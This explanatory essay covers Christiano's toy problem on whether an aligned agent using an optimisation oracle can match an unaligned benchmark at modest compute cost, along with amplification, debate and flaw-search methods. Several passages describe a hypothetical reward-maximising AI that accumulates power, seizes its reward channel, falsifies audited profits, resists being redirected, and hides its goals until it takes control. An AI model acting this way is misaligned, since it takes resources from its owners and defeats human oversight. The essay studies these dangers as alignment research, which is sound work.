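# Can an aligned agent match an expensive optimiser at a modest extra cost in compute?

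## The toy problem: a box that returns the best input

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems do what their users intend. Its researchers also care how much computing power this takes, because if an aligned system needs a thousand times as much as an unaligned one, somebody in a hurry will build the unaligned one. *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (2019), a post by Paul Christiano on the forum LessWrong, turns this concern into a small mathematical puzzle. It describes a box that accepts any scoring rule and returns the input with the highest score. Such a box makes it easy to build a capable AI that maximises a number, whatever this does to anyone's interests. The puzzle is whether the same box could also produce an AI that is equally capable, works for its users, and needs only modestly more computing power.

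### The box and its price

Let U be a program that takes a string of n bits (zeros and ones) and returns a score. U is the objective, and c(U) is the cost of running it once. There are 2^n different strings of n bits. The box, which Christiano calls Opt, takes the program U and finds the best of them:

Opt(U) = the string x that makes U(x) largest, at a cost of n × c(U).

Suppose a factory machine has 40 switches. A string of 40 bits describes one way to set them, and U simulates the machine with those settings and returns its hourly output. Each simulation takes a millisecond. Trying every combination would take about 1.1 trillion simulations, or roughly 35 years. Opt uses as much compute as 40 simulations and returns the best combination in 40 milliseconds.

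No known procedure can match Opt on every objective with anywhere near as little compute, and there is good reason to think that none could. Suppose an objective U gives a score of 1 to a single secret string and 0 to all the others. Each zero rules out only the string that was tried, so a procedure that can only run U has to try practically all of them in the worst case. A procedure might instead read U's code, but if it always succeeded with as little compute as Opt, most complexity theorists would be wrong about how hard search is. Wei Dai objected in a comment under the post that the worst case requires 2^n evaluations, and Christiano agreed. The toy problem simply assumes that Opt exists. Its users have black-box access, meaning that they can submit objectives and read answers but can't see or change how the box finds them. The objectives they submit are ordinary programs that don't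 call Opt.

If U involves chance, a string has no single score. In that case, Christiano suggests imagining that Opt returns a random string within one standard deviation of the best expected score. He does not think the details matter much.

### Strings that are programs

Computers store programs as bits, so a search over bit strings can be a search over programs. For example, U could run its input as a program, under a time limit, on ten thousand labelled X-rays and count the correct diagnoses. Opt(U) is then the best diagnostic program that fits into n bits. The person who wrote U doesn't need to know how that program works, and may be unable to work it out afterwards.

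Opt resembles machine learning, though Christiano calls the similarity vague. Engineers who train a neural network choose a measure of success, and training then sets the network's weights, which are also a long string of bits. One large difference is that present-day training is a local search, as the alignment researcher Rohin Shah noted in a comment on Christiano's post. It improves the current model in many small steps, so it can stall at a mediocre one. Opt goes straight to the best string, which removes the difficulty of optimisation and leaves only the question of what to optimise.

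### An unaligned agent from two calls

Christiano uses the box to define a simple AI that nobody should want to run. He leaves out the details, but they are easy to fill in.

The designers first collect data from many sensors. One of these is a reward channel, a stream of numbers that the designers want to be high, such as a company's audited profit or the presses of an approval button.

They then call Opt to find a predictive model M. A natural objective for this call looks at the record of what the sensors registered and asks how probable M considered each observation beforehand:

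U₁(M) = the sum, over all times t, of log M(observation at t | everything before t).

A program that gave high probability to what happened scores close to zero, and one that repeatedly gave low probability to the data scores far below zero. The data includes the reward, so M learns to predict the reward too.

The second call looks for a policy, written π, which is a program that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Its objective lets π interact with M for T steps and adds up the rewards:

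U₂(π) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, as predicted by M.

During this search, π interacts only with M's simulation of the world. The designers then connect the winning policy to real sensors and controls. If both programs are n bits long, the total compute for the search is n × c(U₁) + n × c(U₂).

Christiano concedes that the design is not a great one. One obvious weakness is that the data were collected before π existed, so M may be wrong about the very situations π would steer into. But the design works as a benchmark because it is easy to state, takes little compute for anyone who owns the box, and would be very capable with enough data and a large enough n.

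It would also be dangerous, because U₂ counts only reward. If the channel reports profit and T covers twenty years, a policy that spends its first two years gathering capital, computers and political allies will probably have earned more by the end than one that gets straight to work, and Opt returns the policy that scores highest. This can happen even if the objective doesn't mention power. Christiano expects this outcome when the time horizon is long and the reward channel is hard to influence. If the channel is easy to influence, a simpler plan may score higher. Shah expects the agent to seize control of the channel, after which the reward no longer measures anything the designers cared about. In both cases, the policy has no reason to give back what it gained, because it would lose reward whenever people wanted to use those resources for something else.

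The argument needs M to be good enough to predict how capital and allies turn into profit, and the puzzle concerns only that case. With little data or a small n, M would not be good enough, and the agent would be harmless merely because it is incompetent.

An AI that did not seek influence would be safer, but it would not match the benchmark, and whoever ran the benchmark would end up with the resources. Christiano asks for an AI that acquires influence just as effectively, uses it to give people "security and resources to reflect and grow wiser", and remains responsive to their instructions. This agent and the benchmark might behave almost identically for years, but they would differ in whether anyone could redirect them and in who benefits from what they have gained. The aligned agent may use at most a constant factor more compute than the benchmark. As Shah pointed out, its designers will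 certainly need the box, Opt, because without it they would face the exponential search that the benchmark's designers avoid. They still have to decide what to ask the box to maximise.

### From the steering problem to the box

Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and went on to alignment research at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. He was at the Alignment Research Center when Filan (2021) interviewed him. The puzzle's origins predate these posts. In a 2014 document, later abridged as *The Steering Problem*, he asked whether someone with black-box access to human-level cognitive abilities could write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities. He modelled each ability as a box that meets a given specification. One box, for example, assigns probabilities to statements, and its judgments are never predictably worse than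 those of a particular human called Hugh.

Such boxes do not solve the problem by themselves. An AI that runs an academic conference by imitating successful organisers can never do better than they did. If it instead maximises the participants' reported satisfaction, the organisers get whatever the survey measures. Christiano also listed an extreme ability, unlimited computation, as a box that runs any algorithm in a single time step, and wrote that even with this box the solution was not immediately clear. Opt is also imaginary but less extreme. Using it takes compute, so one can ask how much compute an aligned agent needs.

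In the short forum post that announced the document, also titled *The steering problem*, Christiano identified a gap: engineers might introduce unwanted goals while building the abilities themselves. It is hard to ignore when the box returns entire programs.

In March 2018 Christiano described an unaligned benchmark, an explicit rival for aligned systems, in some technical detail. It combined the search method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, with a learned model of the environment and a reward function fitted to human scores. He argued that the further aligned systems fall short of such a benchmark, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on alignment and accept the risk. The post of 28 June 2019 reduced this design to two calls to Opt. Christiano explained in the comments that the simple setting was mostly meant to narrow the search for solutions, or to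 make it easier to show that there are none. He would have counted a proof of impossibility as progress, because it would indicate what a solution must look like in more realistic cases.

### Amplification and debate

By 2019 Christiano had worked on two methods for supervising a model whose work is too complicated for a human to check. Both come up throughout the discussion of Opt.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts iterated amplification with a human expert H and a model X that answers questions at random. H splits a question into smaller ones, passes these to copies of X, and composes an answer from the replies. H and the copies of X form a team called Amplify^H(X), and X learns to predict the team's answers on its own. At first the replies are useless and X learns only what H can answer unaided, but this already makes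 X a better assistant, so the team improves and X has better answers to learn from. If every question splits into three, after ten further rounds X's answer replaces a tree of questions with 3^10, or about 59,000, at the bottom.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-coded program split up the questions in place of a human. X learned almost as fast as it did from the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. The experiments don't show whether people can split up the messy tasks the method is meant for.

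*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two models answer the same question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks a winner. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one model answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point at which the argument stops, not compare every merit of the two places. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. In a first experiment, debate raised the accuracy of a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit from 59.4% to 88.9%.

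Work on the rules of debate continues. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduced the computation an honest debater needs. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes honesty each side's best strategy whatever the other side does.

### "Is there an x?" and "Is there an x that survives every y?"

Complexity theory has terms for what Opt can and cannot do. Let H now be a fast checking program, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. The class P contains the questions that such a program can answer directly. NP contains the questions of the form "is there an x such that H accepts x?" Σ2P (read "sigma-two-P") contains the questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, H accepts the pair x and y?"

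Wei Dai's comments illustrate the difference with ciphers. Whether a given cipher has a flaw is an NP question, because anyone who sees the attack can test it. The question of whether a fast cipher without flaws exists is in Σ2P, because someone who has the right cipher must still rule out every possible attack. Dai observed that individual researchers find flaws, but settling on a good design takes contests across the whole field.

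One call to Opt answers an NP question. Let U(x) be 1 if H accepts x and 0 otherwise. The answer is yes if the returned string scores 1 and no if it scores 0, since Opt would have returned a higher-scoring string if there were one. This method fails for Σ2P. There U(x) should be 1 only if x passes the check against every y, so evaluating U once already requires searching through all the ys. Opt still multiplies c(U) by only n, but c(U) is now enormous. Most complexity theorists believe that Σ2P contains questions outside NP, although nobody has proved it.

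Wei Dai placed building the unaligned benchmark in NP at most, since each call looks for one high-scoring string. He placed designing an aligned AI in Σ2P, because it requires finding a design with no flaws. Debate can handle harder problems still. Two statements, a claim and a rebuttal, correspond to Σ2P, and each further exchange adds another layer of "there is" and "for every". If the number of statements may grow as a fixed power of the question's size, ideal debaters before a fast judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect only a tiny part of the transcript, and that the number of places inspected grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

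Irving and colleagues offer these correspondences as analogies, and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The analogies still show where the difficulty with the box lies. When Wei Dai asked whether Opt corresponds to NP while amplification and debate correspond to something higher, Christiano said yes. Amplification has another drawback here, because it trains a sequence of agents and, with only Opt available, each agent may need its own call, whereas the benchmark makes two calls in total.

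## What counts as matching the benchmark

Whether those extra calls rule out amplification depends on how much extra compute the aligned agent may use and on what it has to match. Christiano's post allowed at most a constant-factor increase in compute. Ideally, the extra compute would shrink to zero as a share of the benchmark's as the models become more complex. The agent had to match the benchmark's ability to gain influence.

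### Four limits on cost

Let C be the benchmark's total compute. The overhead is the aligned agent's total compute divided by C, so an overhead of 1 means that alignment requires no extra compute.

Christiano's ideal is an overhead that approaches 1 as C grows, which happens whenever the extra compute grows more slowly than C. He had already set this target in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (2017), where he counted the resources used for alignment research as well as the compute for running the system. A constant-factor overhead stays below a fixed number however large C gets. In the comments under the toy problem, Christiano was open to a looser standard, a polynomial slowdown, which usually means that the aligned agent's compute is at most some fixed power of C. In the same comments, Wei Dai suggested starting with no limit at all.

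The table gives one example of each, with compute in steps.

| Limit | Example of the aligned agent's compute | Overhead if C is a million | Overhead if C is a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing extra cost | C + √C | 1.001 | 1.000001 |
| Constant factor | 3 × C | 3 | 3 |
| Polynomial slowdown | C × √C | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| No limit | 2^C | a number with about 300,000 digits | a number with about 300 billion digits |

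These limits concern how the overhead grows, but its size can matter more. An agent that always uses a million times as much compute as the benchmark has a constant-factor overhead, but hardly anyone would use it. The polynomial example in the table uses less compute than that agent for every benchmark below a trillion steps.

### Outputs, reward and influence

An aligned agent could match at least three things: what the benchmark does, how much reward it gets, and how much influence it gains. A small example shows how an agent can match some of these without matching the rest.

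Suppose the benchmark runs a trading company for ten years, starting with £1 million. Its reward is the profit in the final audited accounts. It reinvests everything, doubles the company's capital every two years and ends with £32 million. It also buys assets that auditors tend to overvalue, so the accounts show a profit of £40 million instead of the true £31 million.

A forger could break into the auditors' computer on the first day and enter a profit of £40 million. It would match the benchmark's reward, but the company would have only £1 million. An honest agent might make different trades, end with the same £32 million as the benchmark and report a profit of £31 million. It would have as much money as the benchmark, but different outputs and a lower reward. An agent that copied the benchmark's every action would match its reward, money and outputs, but it would also refuse to hand over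 the money when the owners asked for it.

Identical outputs are therefore too strict a requirement. The aligned agent has to act differently at least when people give it instructions that the benchmark would ignore. Reward is the easiest of the three to compute, since it is the number in the benchmark's second call to Opt, but the forger can match it without being able to compete with anyone. The competition is over influence, which nobody has a formula for. The company's capital is a crude measure of it, because £32 million buys more influence for an agent with political allies than for one without them.

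### Replacing a well-motivated human

Christiano's *The Steering Problem* defines usefulness by whether one agent could replace another, which avoids the need to measure influence. The agent to replace is Hugh, the human whose abilities the boxes match. Suppose another box, H, simulates Hugh or consults him remotely, and takes as long to use as one of those boxes. A project may use as many copies of H as its resources allow. A program P is at least as useful as Hugh for some purpose if people can efficiently convert every project that uses H for this purpose into one that uses P. The new project shouldn't take much longer, need much more computation, labour or other resources, or have significant additional side effects.

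For example, a publisher might have 20 copies of Hugh translate a novel, one chapter each, and a 21st copy make the style consistent. P translates equally well and uses no more compute, but it occasionally drops a sentence, so an editor has to compare every page with the original. The overhead in compute is 1, but the conversion fails because of the hours the editor spends checking. Since the definition covers every project, one such failure is enough to make P less useful than Hugh for translating novels. Christiano set a looser standard for usefulness in general, which only requires P to do well at the tasks people care most about.

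Hugh isn't a useful standard for abilities far beyond the human level. For these, Christiano asked for systems that work towards their owner's interests and are nearly as effective as the best goal-directed systems that could be built with the same abilities. The toy problem has the same two requirements, with Opt as the ability and the benchmark as the goal-directed system.

The definition also applies to the box with unlimited computation, where trying all 2^n strings takes one step. If Hugh's job was to find the best settings for a machine with 40 switches, P can simulate every combination. But if his job was to organise a conference, P could go through every possible programme, guest list and budget and still need a scoring rule to choose between them. Nobody knows how to write one that captures what makes a conference good.

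P might instead use the box to find the shortest program that reproduces everything Hugh has written, and let this program organise the conference. The program could go wrong in situations unlike any that Hugh wrote about. Even a perfect copy would be only as useful as Hugh, while a rival with the same box could search all policies for the one that makes the most money. So an agent can have unlimited compute and still fall short of the benchmark, because its designers don't know what to compute.

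### Why the cost matters

In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano remarked that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI, since one can build a spreadsheet instead, and that the only question is how much one has to sacrifice. He set a high standard, asking for alignment methods that need little extra data or computation, require no additional engineering for each new domain, and don't rule out particular techniques.

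One reason to require that a proposal match the best unaligned systems is that this leaves researchers less room for wishful thinking. Suppose a proposal forbids developers to use a certain training technique. This will clearly put them at a disadvantage, but it's very hard to know how large, because the technique may turn out to be marginal or the best systems may come to depend on it. People who like the proposal can easily persuade themselves that the disadvantage will be acceptable. Christiano thought it much easier to tell whether a proposal could plausibly match the best unaligned systems. He also expected that a method that works for every technique researchers can foresee would be more likely to work for those they can't.

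Christiano's other reason is that developers can't use a much less efficient method unless their competitors do too. If safety takes a lot of extra compute, the most efficient systems will by default belong to whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Governments could require everyone to spend the extra compute. He called such rules a huge headache within one country and expected worse between countries, since a cautious country might fall behind a less prudent one. He believed society would accept some loss of efficiency for alignment, but that a larger loss would make coordination harder.

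Only the argument about honesty favours a sharp limit. If the aim is to make coordination easier, every reduction in overhead helps, and an overhead of 2 is much better than one of 10, even if neither vanishes.

### From compute to months

The price is easier to judge as a delay. If a developer's compute grows g-fold every year, after d years it has grown by a factor of g^d. A developer whose aligned agent costs k times as much as the benchmark can match today's benchmark once g^d equals k. The delay is therefore

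d = log k / log g years.

If compute grows fivefold a year, a twofold overhead means a delay of about five months, a tenfold overhead about 17 months, and a thousandfold overhead about four years and three months. If compute only doubles every year, the same overheads mean delays of one year, three years and four months, and ten years. The amplification experiments of 2018 doubled the computation per question. With fivefold growth, that would mean a delay of five months if the ratio were the same for large systems, which can't be established from experiments on small puzzles.

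The four limits on extra compute imply quite different delays for the aligned developer. With a constant-factor overhead, it stays the same number of months behind. If the overhead vanishes, so does the delay. In the polynomial example, C × √C, a developer with compute B can match a benchmark that uses B^(2/3). If B grows fivefold in a year, the benchmark within reach grows only 2.9-fold. A developer of unaligned systems achieves that growth in eight months, so the gap widens by four months every year. With an overhead like 2^C, the aligned developer hardly advances, and the gap widens by almost a year every year.

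The calculation assumes that both budgets grow at the same rate and that the benchmark's owners don't use their lead to get further ahead. A richer developer could avoid the wait by buying k times as much compute at once. But even a five-month lead could matter a great deal if the benchmark uses it to gather capital and allies, which would let it buy compute faster than its competitors.

### If the standard is out of reach

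Christiano intended to keep the standard strict and to weaken it only if he found a fundamental obstacle. A commenter on *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* doubted that this was wise, because the requirements did not seem strictly necessary for a good outcome, and researchers might never find out if they were impossible to meet. The commenter gave the example of robustness, meaning that a system never fails catastrophically, even on unfamiliar inputs. Perhaps nobody can ever prove that a system is robust, even though every system people train is robust enough in practice. Researchers might then work for years without either succeeding or learning why they could not. The commenter thought researchers would have to find an obstacle mainly through conceptual thinking and was pessimistic about that, though with less confidence, because conceptual thinking has occasionally been very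 important.

Wei Dai raised a similar problem in the comments under the toy problem. To prove that no aligned AI is possible, one would have to show that every design has a flaw. Christiano replied that there is often an argument for why a design problem is impossible, though he granted that one might be out of luck. But in Dai's experience of cryptography, comparable questions, such as whether every cipher faster than a certain speed is insecure, remain unsolved. He said that many people's failed attempts to design a secure cipher that fast are only very weak evidence that it is impossible.

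A proof should be easier to find for Opt than for real machine learning, because Opt has an exact definition, but such a proof would settle less. Christiano wondered whether impossibility results would be strong enough to guide action or convince a sceptic.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proved a limit that might look like the missing obstacle. In Nayebi's model, N agents, some of them human and some AI, have to agree about M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the actual state, exchange messages and update the scores they expect. They have reached agreement when, with high probability, the expectations of any two agents differ by at most a small tolerance ε on every objective. For some choices of objectives and starting beliefs, every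 possible procedure needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits

of communication, however much computing power the agents have.

The bound is low when there are few agents and objectives. For five agents, ten objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, it is about 1,700 bits, or two or three lines of text, ignoring the constant factor. It becomes a serious obstacle if the number of objectives is astronomically large, and Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a short list of values instead of trying to encode every value.

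Nayebi also gives a stronger bound, which grows with the number of possible states. It applies to procedures in which the agents first arrive at common starting beliefs and no single bit can shift the likelihoods by more than a fixed factor. If the states are the 2^40 settings of the factory machine, two agents whose initial beliefs are 0.1 apart on Nayebi's scale might have to exchange around 440 billion bits (55 gigabytes) about a single objective, again ignoring the constant factor.

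Nayebi calls these quantities alignment overheads, but they measure communication, not search. The model includes no unaligned agent, so it gives no ratio of an aligned agent's resource use to a benchmark's. The bound is even compatible with Christiano's ideal, because if C keeps growing while the numbers of agents, objectives and states stay fixed, the minimum number of bits shrinks towards zero as a share of the total.

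Nayebi gives separate time bounds for agents with limited computing power. One applies to procedures in which agents sample from one another's beliefs before they talk. In the worst case, these procedures take time exponential in the number of states, because the agents may disagree only about a very rare event and need an enormous number of samples to encounter it. This bound is closer to a measure of compute, but it covers reaching agreement by one family of methods, which is a different task from searching for a capable policy.

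### A recipe for every AI?

In an earlier exchange with Wei Dai, Christiano had described a broader aim, which was to find a way to transform an arbitrary AI into an aligned one with a fixed amount of work. Dai asked whether he meant a transformation T such that, for any AI A, T(A) is aligned and as efficient as A. If so, Dai thought T obviously doesn't exist. One difficulty is that A might be a finished program whose goal is built into all its parts. Somebody would have to work out how to replace the goal without damaging the rest, and there is no reason to expect this to take the same amount of work for every program.

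Christiano then described a more modest goal. For each research programme that might lead to powerful AI, he wanted a recipe that uses the programme's intermediate products, such as its hardware, type of model and optimisation algorithm, to build an aligned system that can compete with whatever else the programme produces. The extra work could grow with the size of the programme, but more slowly. He suspected that such recipes exist for some programmes and not for others. If he could show that a programme had none, he expected he could convince people to treat that programme with care.

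Dai objected that recipes for two programmes, A and B, might not be enough. Somebody could combine their techniques to build an unaligned AI more efficient than either programme could produce, with no aligned system to match it. A meaningful claim would then have to treat all the world's research as one programme. Christiano planned to handle A, B and the combination one at a time, in an order that depended on what people seemed likely to deploy. He expected the combination would often cause no new trouble once A and B each had a recipe, but he also said the plan had little chance of success without new concepts.

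Dai's doubts about efficiency were more general. He was almost certain that efficient aligned AIs are possible, so he didn't expect anyone to find a fundamental reason why people can't build them. But he thought they would take much more time and other resources to build, for many messy reasons. An AI that serves complex human values is itself more complex than one with a simple goal, so it is harder to design, maintain and protect from attack.

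The toy problem avoids some of these difficulties. Opt is the only technique, so there are no combinations to consider, and a recipe only has to specify which objectives to submit and what to do with the answers. But the overhead measures only compute, so a solution could have an overhead close to 1 and still need years of additional engineering, the kind of burden Dai had in mind.

### Starting without a limit

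When the toy problem appeared in 2019, Dai proposed first solving an easier version, in which the aligned AI could use far more training data than the benchmark or make many more calls to Opt. If researchers couldn't solve even this version, that would be fairly strong evidence that a competitive aligned AI is impossible or beyond their abilities. It would also be worth knowing if somebody proposed a design and nobody could tell whether it was aligned. Dai suggested working out how to run amplification or debate with as many calls as necessary, so that people could look for flaws.

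Christiano replied that without a limit on extra compute, it was unclear what would count as a solution. He asked whether it would be enough to imitate a human and run the imitation very fast. He thought working out the details of such a proposal was worthwhile but not a top priority, because he didn't expect the difficulties to be similar. He was willing to relax the limit, for instance to a polynomial slowdown, but thought dropping it was probably a mistake.

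Dai guessed that a fast imitation would not count, because an imitated human might have selfish goals. The thread ends with his suggestion that if Christiano had a specification of what counts as a solution to the original problem, they could remove the parts about competitiveness and keep the rest.

Dai had a point, because the toy problem defines Opt exactly, sets a fairly exact benchmark and limits the compute overhead, but describes the aligned agent only in ordinary language. A researcher could calculate a proposed agent's overhead exactly and still not know whether the agent meets that description. Christiano's worry is also reasonable, because a sped-up imitation of a human, even a kind one, would not necessarily help anyone use what Opt finds, which is the source of all the benchmark's power.

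## What a limited number of calls to the box can do

An aligned agent needs the box to be as capable as the benchmark, and every use of the box takes compute. Together with a limit on the overhead, this suggests that the agent's designers can afford only a few large searches. The argument goes as follows:

1. Nobody can build a substitute for Opt that works at Opt's price.
2. So the designers of a competitive agent have to call Opt itself.
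3. A full-size call, which searches over strings as long as the benchmark's, costs about as much as one of the benchmark's own two calls.
4. So if the overhead has to stay below a fixed number, the number of full-size calls does too.

If all full-size calls use the same amount of compute, an overhead of k allows 2k of them. An overhead of 10 allows 20, one of which is used for the predictive model M. A method like amplification, which might need a new call for every agent in a long sequence, would soon use up these calls.

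### How firm the limit is

A substitute for Opt that worked on every objective would overturn much of what complexity theorists believe. But the benchmark submits only two objectives, and these may be much easier than the worst case. Records of the real world are full of regularities, and engineers already train good predictive models without a magic box. So a rival might come close to the benchmark without calling Opt. This would give aligned developers no advantage, because the benchmark's owners could use the same method, and everyone would then have to work out how to align it.

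The designers can also make the benchmark's own two calls and keep M and the reward-seeking policy as raw material, as long as they don't connect that policy to the world. Their overhead is then 1, and only further calls add to it.

A further call to the box uses n × c(U) compute, which is small if the strings are short and the objective is quick to run. Suppose the benchmark searches over policies of a million bits and simulates each for a million steps. This call uses as much compute as 10^12 simulated steps. Now suppose the designers search over inputs of 10,000 bits for one that makes a finished policy give a bad response. If producing and judging a response takes as much compute as one simulated step, the search uses only as much as 10,000 steps, so a hundred million such searches use as much as the benchmark's one call.

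Small searches therefore take almost no compute, as long as each looks at a short stretch of behaviour. But to detect a policy that behaves well for two years and then seizes control, the objective would have to simulate long histories, and the search might take as much compute as one of the benchmark's calls.

Christiano's ideal, an overhead that approaches 1, is much stricter than a constant factor. A single extra full-size call raises the overhead to 1.5, however large the models get. To meet the ideal, the designers would have to find the right policy with no more full-size calls than the benchmark makes. A polynomial slowdown, by contrast, lets the number of calls grow with the size of the problem, which allows quite different methods.

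### Checking one policy

Opt can search for inputs as well as programs. To test a finished policy π, we can give Opt an objective that runs π on an input x and scores how bad the response is. Opt then returns the input that produces the worst response, and π passes this flaw search if that response is acceptable. Christiano listed this as one of the ways Opt may be easier to align than machine learning, where testers can try many inputs and still miss the worst one.

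Buck Shlegeris pointed out in a comment under the post that flaw search is enough to build a system that, in the worst case, does nothing rather than something dangerous. The designers obtain a policy by any method and search for an input on which it behaves badly. If they find one, they don't run the policy.

This requires a program that recognises bad behaviour when it occurs. Such a program is hard to write, especially if a policy hides its goals. Christiano hoped to get it from another call to Opt, and did not expect anyone to write it by hand. To use less compute, he also hoped the original call could be changed so that the returned program includes some useful auxiliary functions.

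The search also covers every input of the given length, including those that will never occur, so the designers may have to discard an excellent policy because of one absurd input. If they discard every policy that Opt returns, their system is harmless but gains no influence, and it doesn't match the benchmark.

### A search inside a search

Discarding bad policies is less useful than finding a good one. The obvious objective for this is

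U(π) = the lowest score that π gets on any input.

Opt(U) would be the policy with the best worst case, but U itself contains a search, which is what prevents a single call from answering Σ2P questions. An oracle is an imagined device that answers every question of a certain kind in one step. As Shlegeris put it, the box is an NP oracle, not a Σ2P oracle.

Suppose that Opt were ordinary code with the same price, so that an objective could contain it. Let the inputs be m bits long, and let s be the cost of running a policy on one input and scoring the response. The inner search costs m × s. This is now the cost of evaluating U once, so the outer search over n-bit policies costs

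n × m × s.

A search for the policy that does best on one known input takes n × s compute, so the nested search takes m times as much, which is a thousand times as much for inputs of 1,000 bits. The slowdown is polynomial but not a constant factor, because it grows with the length of the inputs. Each further layer of search would multiply the compute again.

The increase could be much smaller relative to the benchmark. If the benchmark's objective already simulates a million steps, an inner search that takes as much compute as a thousand steps adds only 0.1%. If ordinary code could do the search with this little compute, P would equal NP, and by a standard result any fixed number of "there is" and "for every" layers would then collapse into P as well. Brute-force search is ordinary code, but it multiplies the compute by 2^m instead of m.

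### Learning from each flaw

Without nested search, the designers can still alternate between searching for a policy and searching for its flaws. Suppose a policy can receive four inputs, three with a probability of 33% each and one with a probability of 1%.

| | Score on each of the three common inputs | Score on the rare input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | −50 | 9.4 |
| Policy B | 9 | 0 | 8.91 |

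The designers regard any score below zero as a flaw. Their first call finds M, and their second finds A, the policy with the highest average. The benchmark would stop here and run A. The designers make a third call, a flaw search, which returns the rare input. They then change the objective so that any policy with a negative score on that input loses 1,000 points. A fourth call returns B, and a fifth finds no input on which B scores below zero, so they run B.

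This takes five calls instead of two, an overhead of 2.5 if every call uses the same amount of compute. If the flaw searches use little compute, only the calls for M, A and B matter, and the overhead is about 1.5. B never scores −50, but in exchange its average is about 5% lower than A's.

The loop is useful when there are too many inputs to list but only a few of them cause trouble. It isn't needed for four inputs, because an objective can test a policy on all of them.

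Computer scientists call this technique counterexample-guided inductive synthesis and use it to write programs that meet an exact specification. An automated solver proposes a program, and a verification tool looks for an input that the program gets wrong. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, describe the technique as particularly popular and effective. Engineers have used it to write short programs that manipulate strings of bits. These successes are only weak evidence about policies for the real world, where the candidates are far larger and nobody has an exact specification.

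The loop can also take too many rounds to be practical. Suppose there are 2^40 policies (about 1.1 trillion), each with a 40-bit serial number, and only one is safe. Every unsafe policy has a slightly higher average than the safe one but fails on one input that is harmless to every other policy. Opt returns an unsafe policy, the flaw search finds the input it fails on, and the designers add that input to the objective. This eliminates only that policy, so the next call returns another unsafe one, and the loop needs about 1.1 trillion rounds to reach the safe policy. With 80-bit serial numbers, it would need about a trillion times as many.

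Choosing better counterexamples would not help. Jha and Seshia relate the number of rounds to the teaching dimension of the candidates, which is the number of examples a helpful teacher needs, in the worst case, to single out the right program. If only one program is correct, the loop can't guarantee success with fewer examples than this. The teaching dimension can be as high as the number of candidates minus one, and it is that high here, because a teacher would have to show the private input of every unsafe policy to single out the safe one. How high it is for realistic classes of programs was still largely an open question. Their earlier paper, *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014), also found that the smallest possible counterexamples don't let the loop solve any problems it can't solve with arbitrary ones, though this result concerns whether the loop succeeds, not how long it takes.

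But designers can depart from the loop when they notice a pattern. If every policy's private input is its own serial number, they will notice this after a few rounds. They can then write an objective that runs each policy on its own serial number, and Opt will find the safe policy in one call.

The case stays hard only if nobody can quickly work out the private input from the policy. For example, a policy might fail on exactly those inputs that a scrambling function turns into the policy's serial number, where the function is easy to run but practically impossible to reverse. Opt can easily find such an input for a given policy, because the flaw search only requires a way to check whether an input is one of them. An objective that can't call Opt can't compute one quickly.

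### Several policies instead of one

Even then, three unsafe policies may be enough, because in the example no input makes more than one policy fail. If the designers stop the loop after three policies and let them vote on every response, at least two will behave well on any input, and the group never fails as long as those two agree. Including the call for M, this takes four full-size calls, an overhead of about 2 if the flaw searches take little compute.

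Less convenient cases require more policies. One can treat the problem as a game in which the designers choose a policy and an opponent chooses an input. The designers lose an amount between 0 and 1 that depends on how badly the policy does on that input. They may choose their policy at random, and they want a mix whose expected loss is low whatever the opponent does. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that small mixes are nearly as good as large ones. If the opponent has c options, the designers can get within ε of the best possible expected loss by picking at random from a list of

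ln(c) / (2ε²)

policies. For 40-bit inputs and an ε of 0.1, this is about 1,400 policies.

To find a suitable list, the designers can give every input a weight and ask Opt for the policy with the lowest weighted average loss. They then raise the weights of the inputs on which this policy did badly and ask again. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, analysed this method for m objectives, which can stand for m inputs. After T rounds, a random choice among the T policies has an expected loss on the worst input that is at most

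√(2 ln(m) / T)

above the lowest worst-case loss of any single policy. Chen and colleagues also tried the method on images of characters that they had corrupted in several ways, with ordinary neural network training in the place of a perfect optimiser. It did significantly better than training for average performance or for each kind of corruption separately.

They also proved that finding a single policy with the same guarantee is NP-hard, even for a short list of objectives. This result applies to a box that can only minimise weighted averages. Opt accepts any program, so for a short list it can find the policy with the best worst case in one call.

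For a long list, even storing the weights is impractical, because 40-bit inputs would require 1.1 trillion of them. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues showed how to avoid this in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*. The weights depend only on the policies produced in earlier rounds, so it is enough to store those policies. With an NP oracle, one can then use them to draw random inputs according to the weights. The underlying method takes about 9 ln(m)/ε² rounds, which is about 25,000 in this example, and doubling the length of the inputs only doubles that number.

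So an owner of Opt can avoid part of the obstacle to nested search, but only by using much more compute. With at least one full-size call per round, 25,000 rounds mean an overhead of at least 12,500. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is a delay of nearly six years. The number of rounds also rises with the length of the inputs, so the overhead stays within a polynomial limit but not a constant one.

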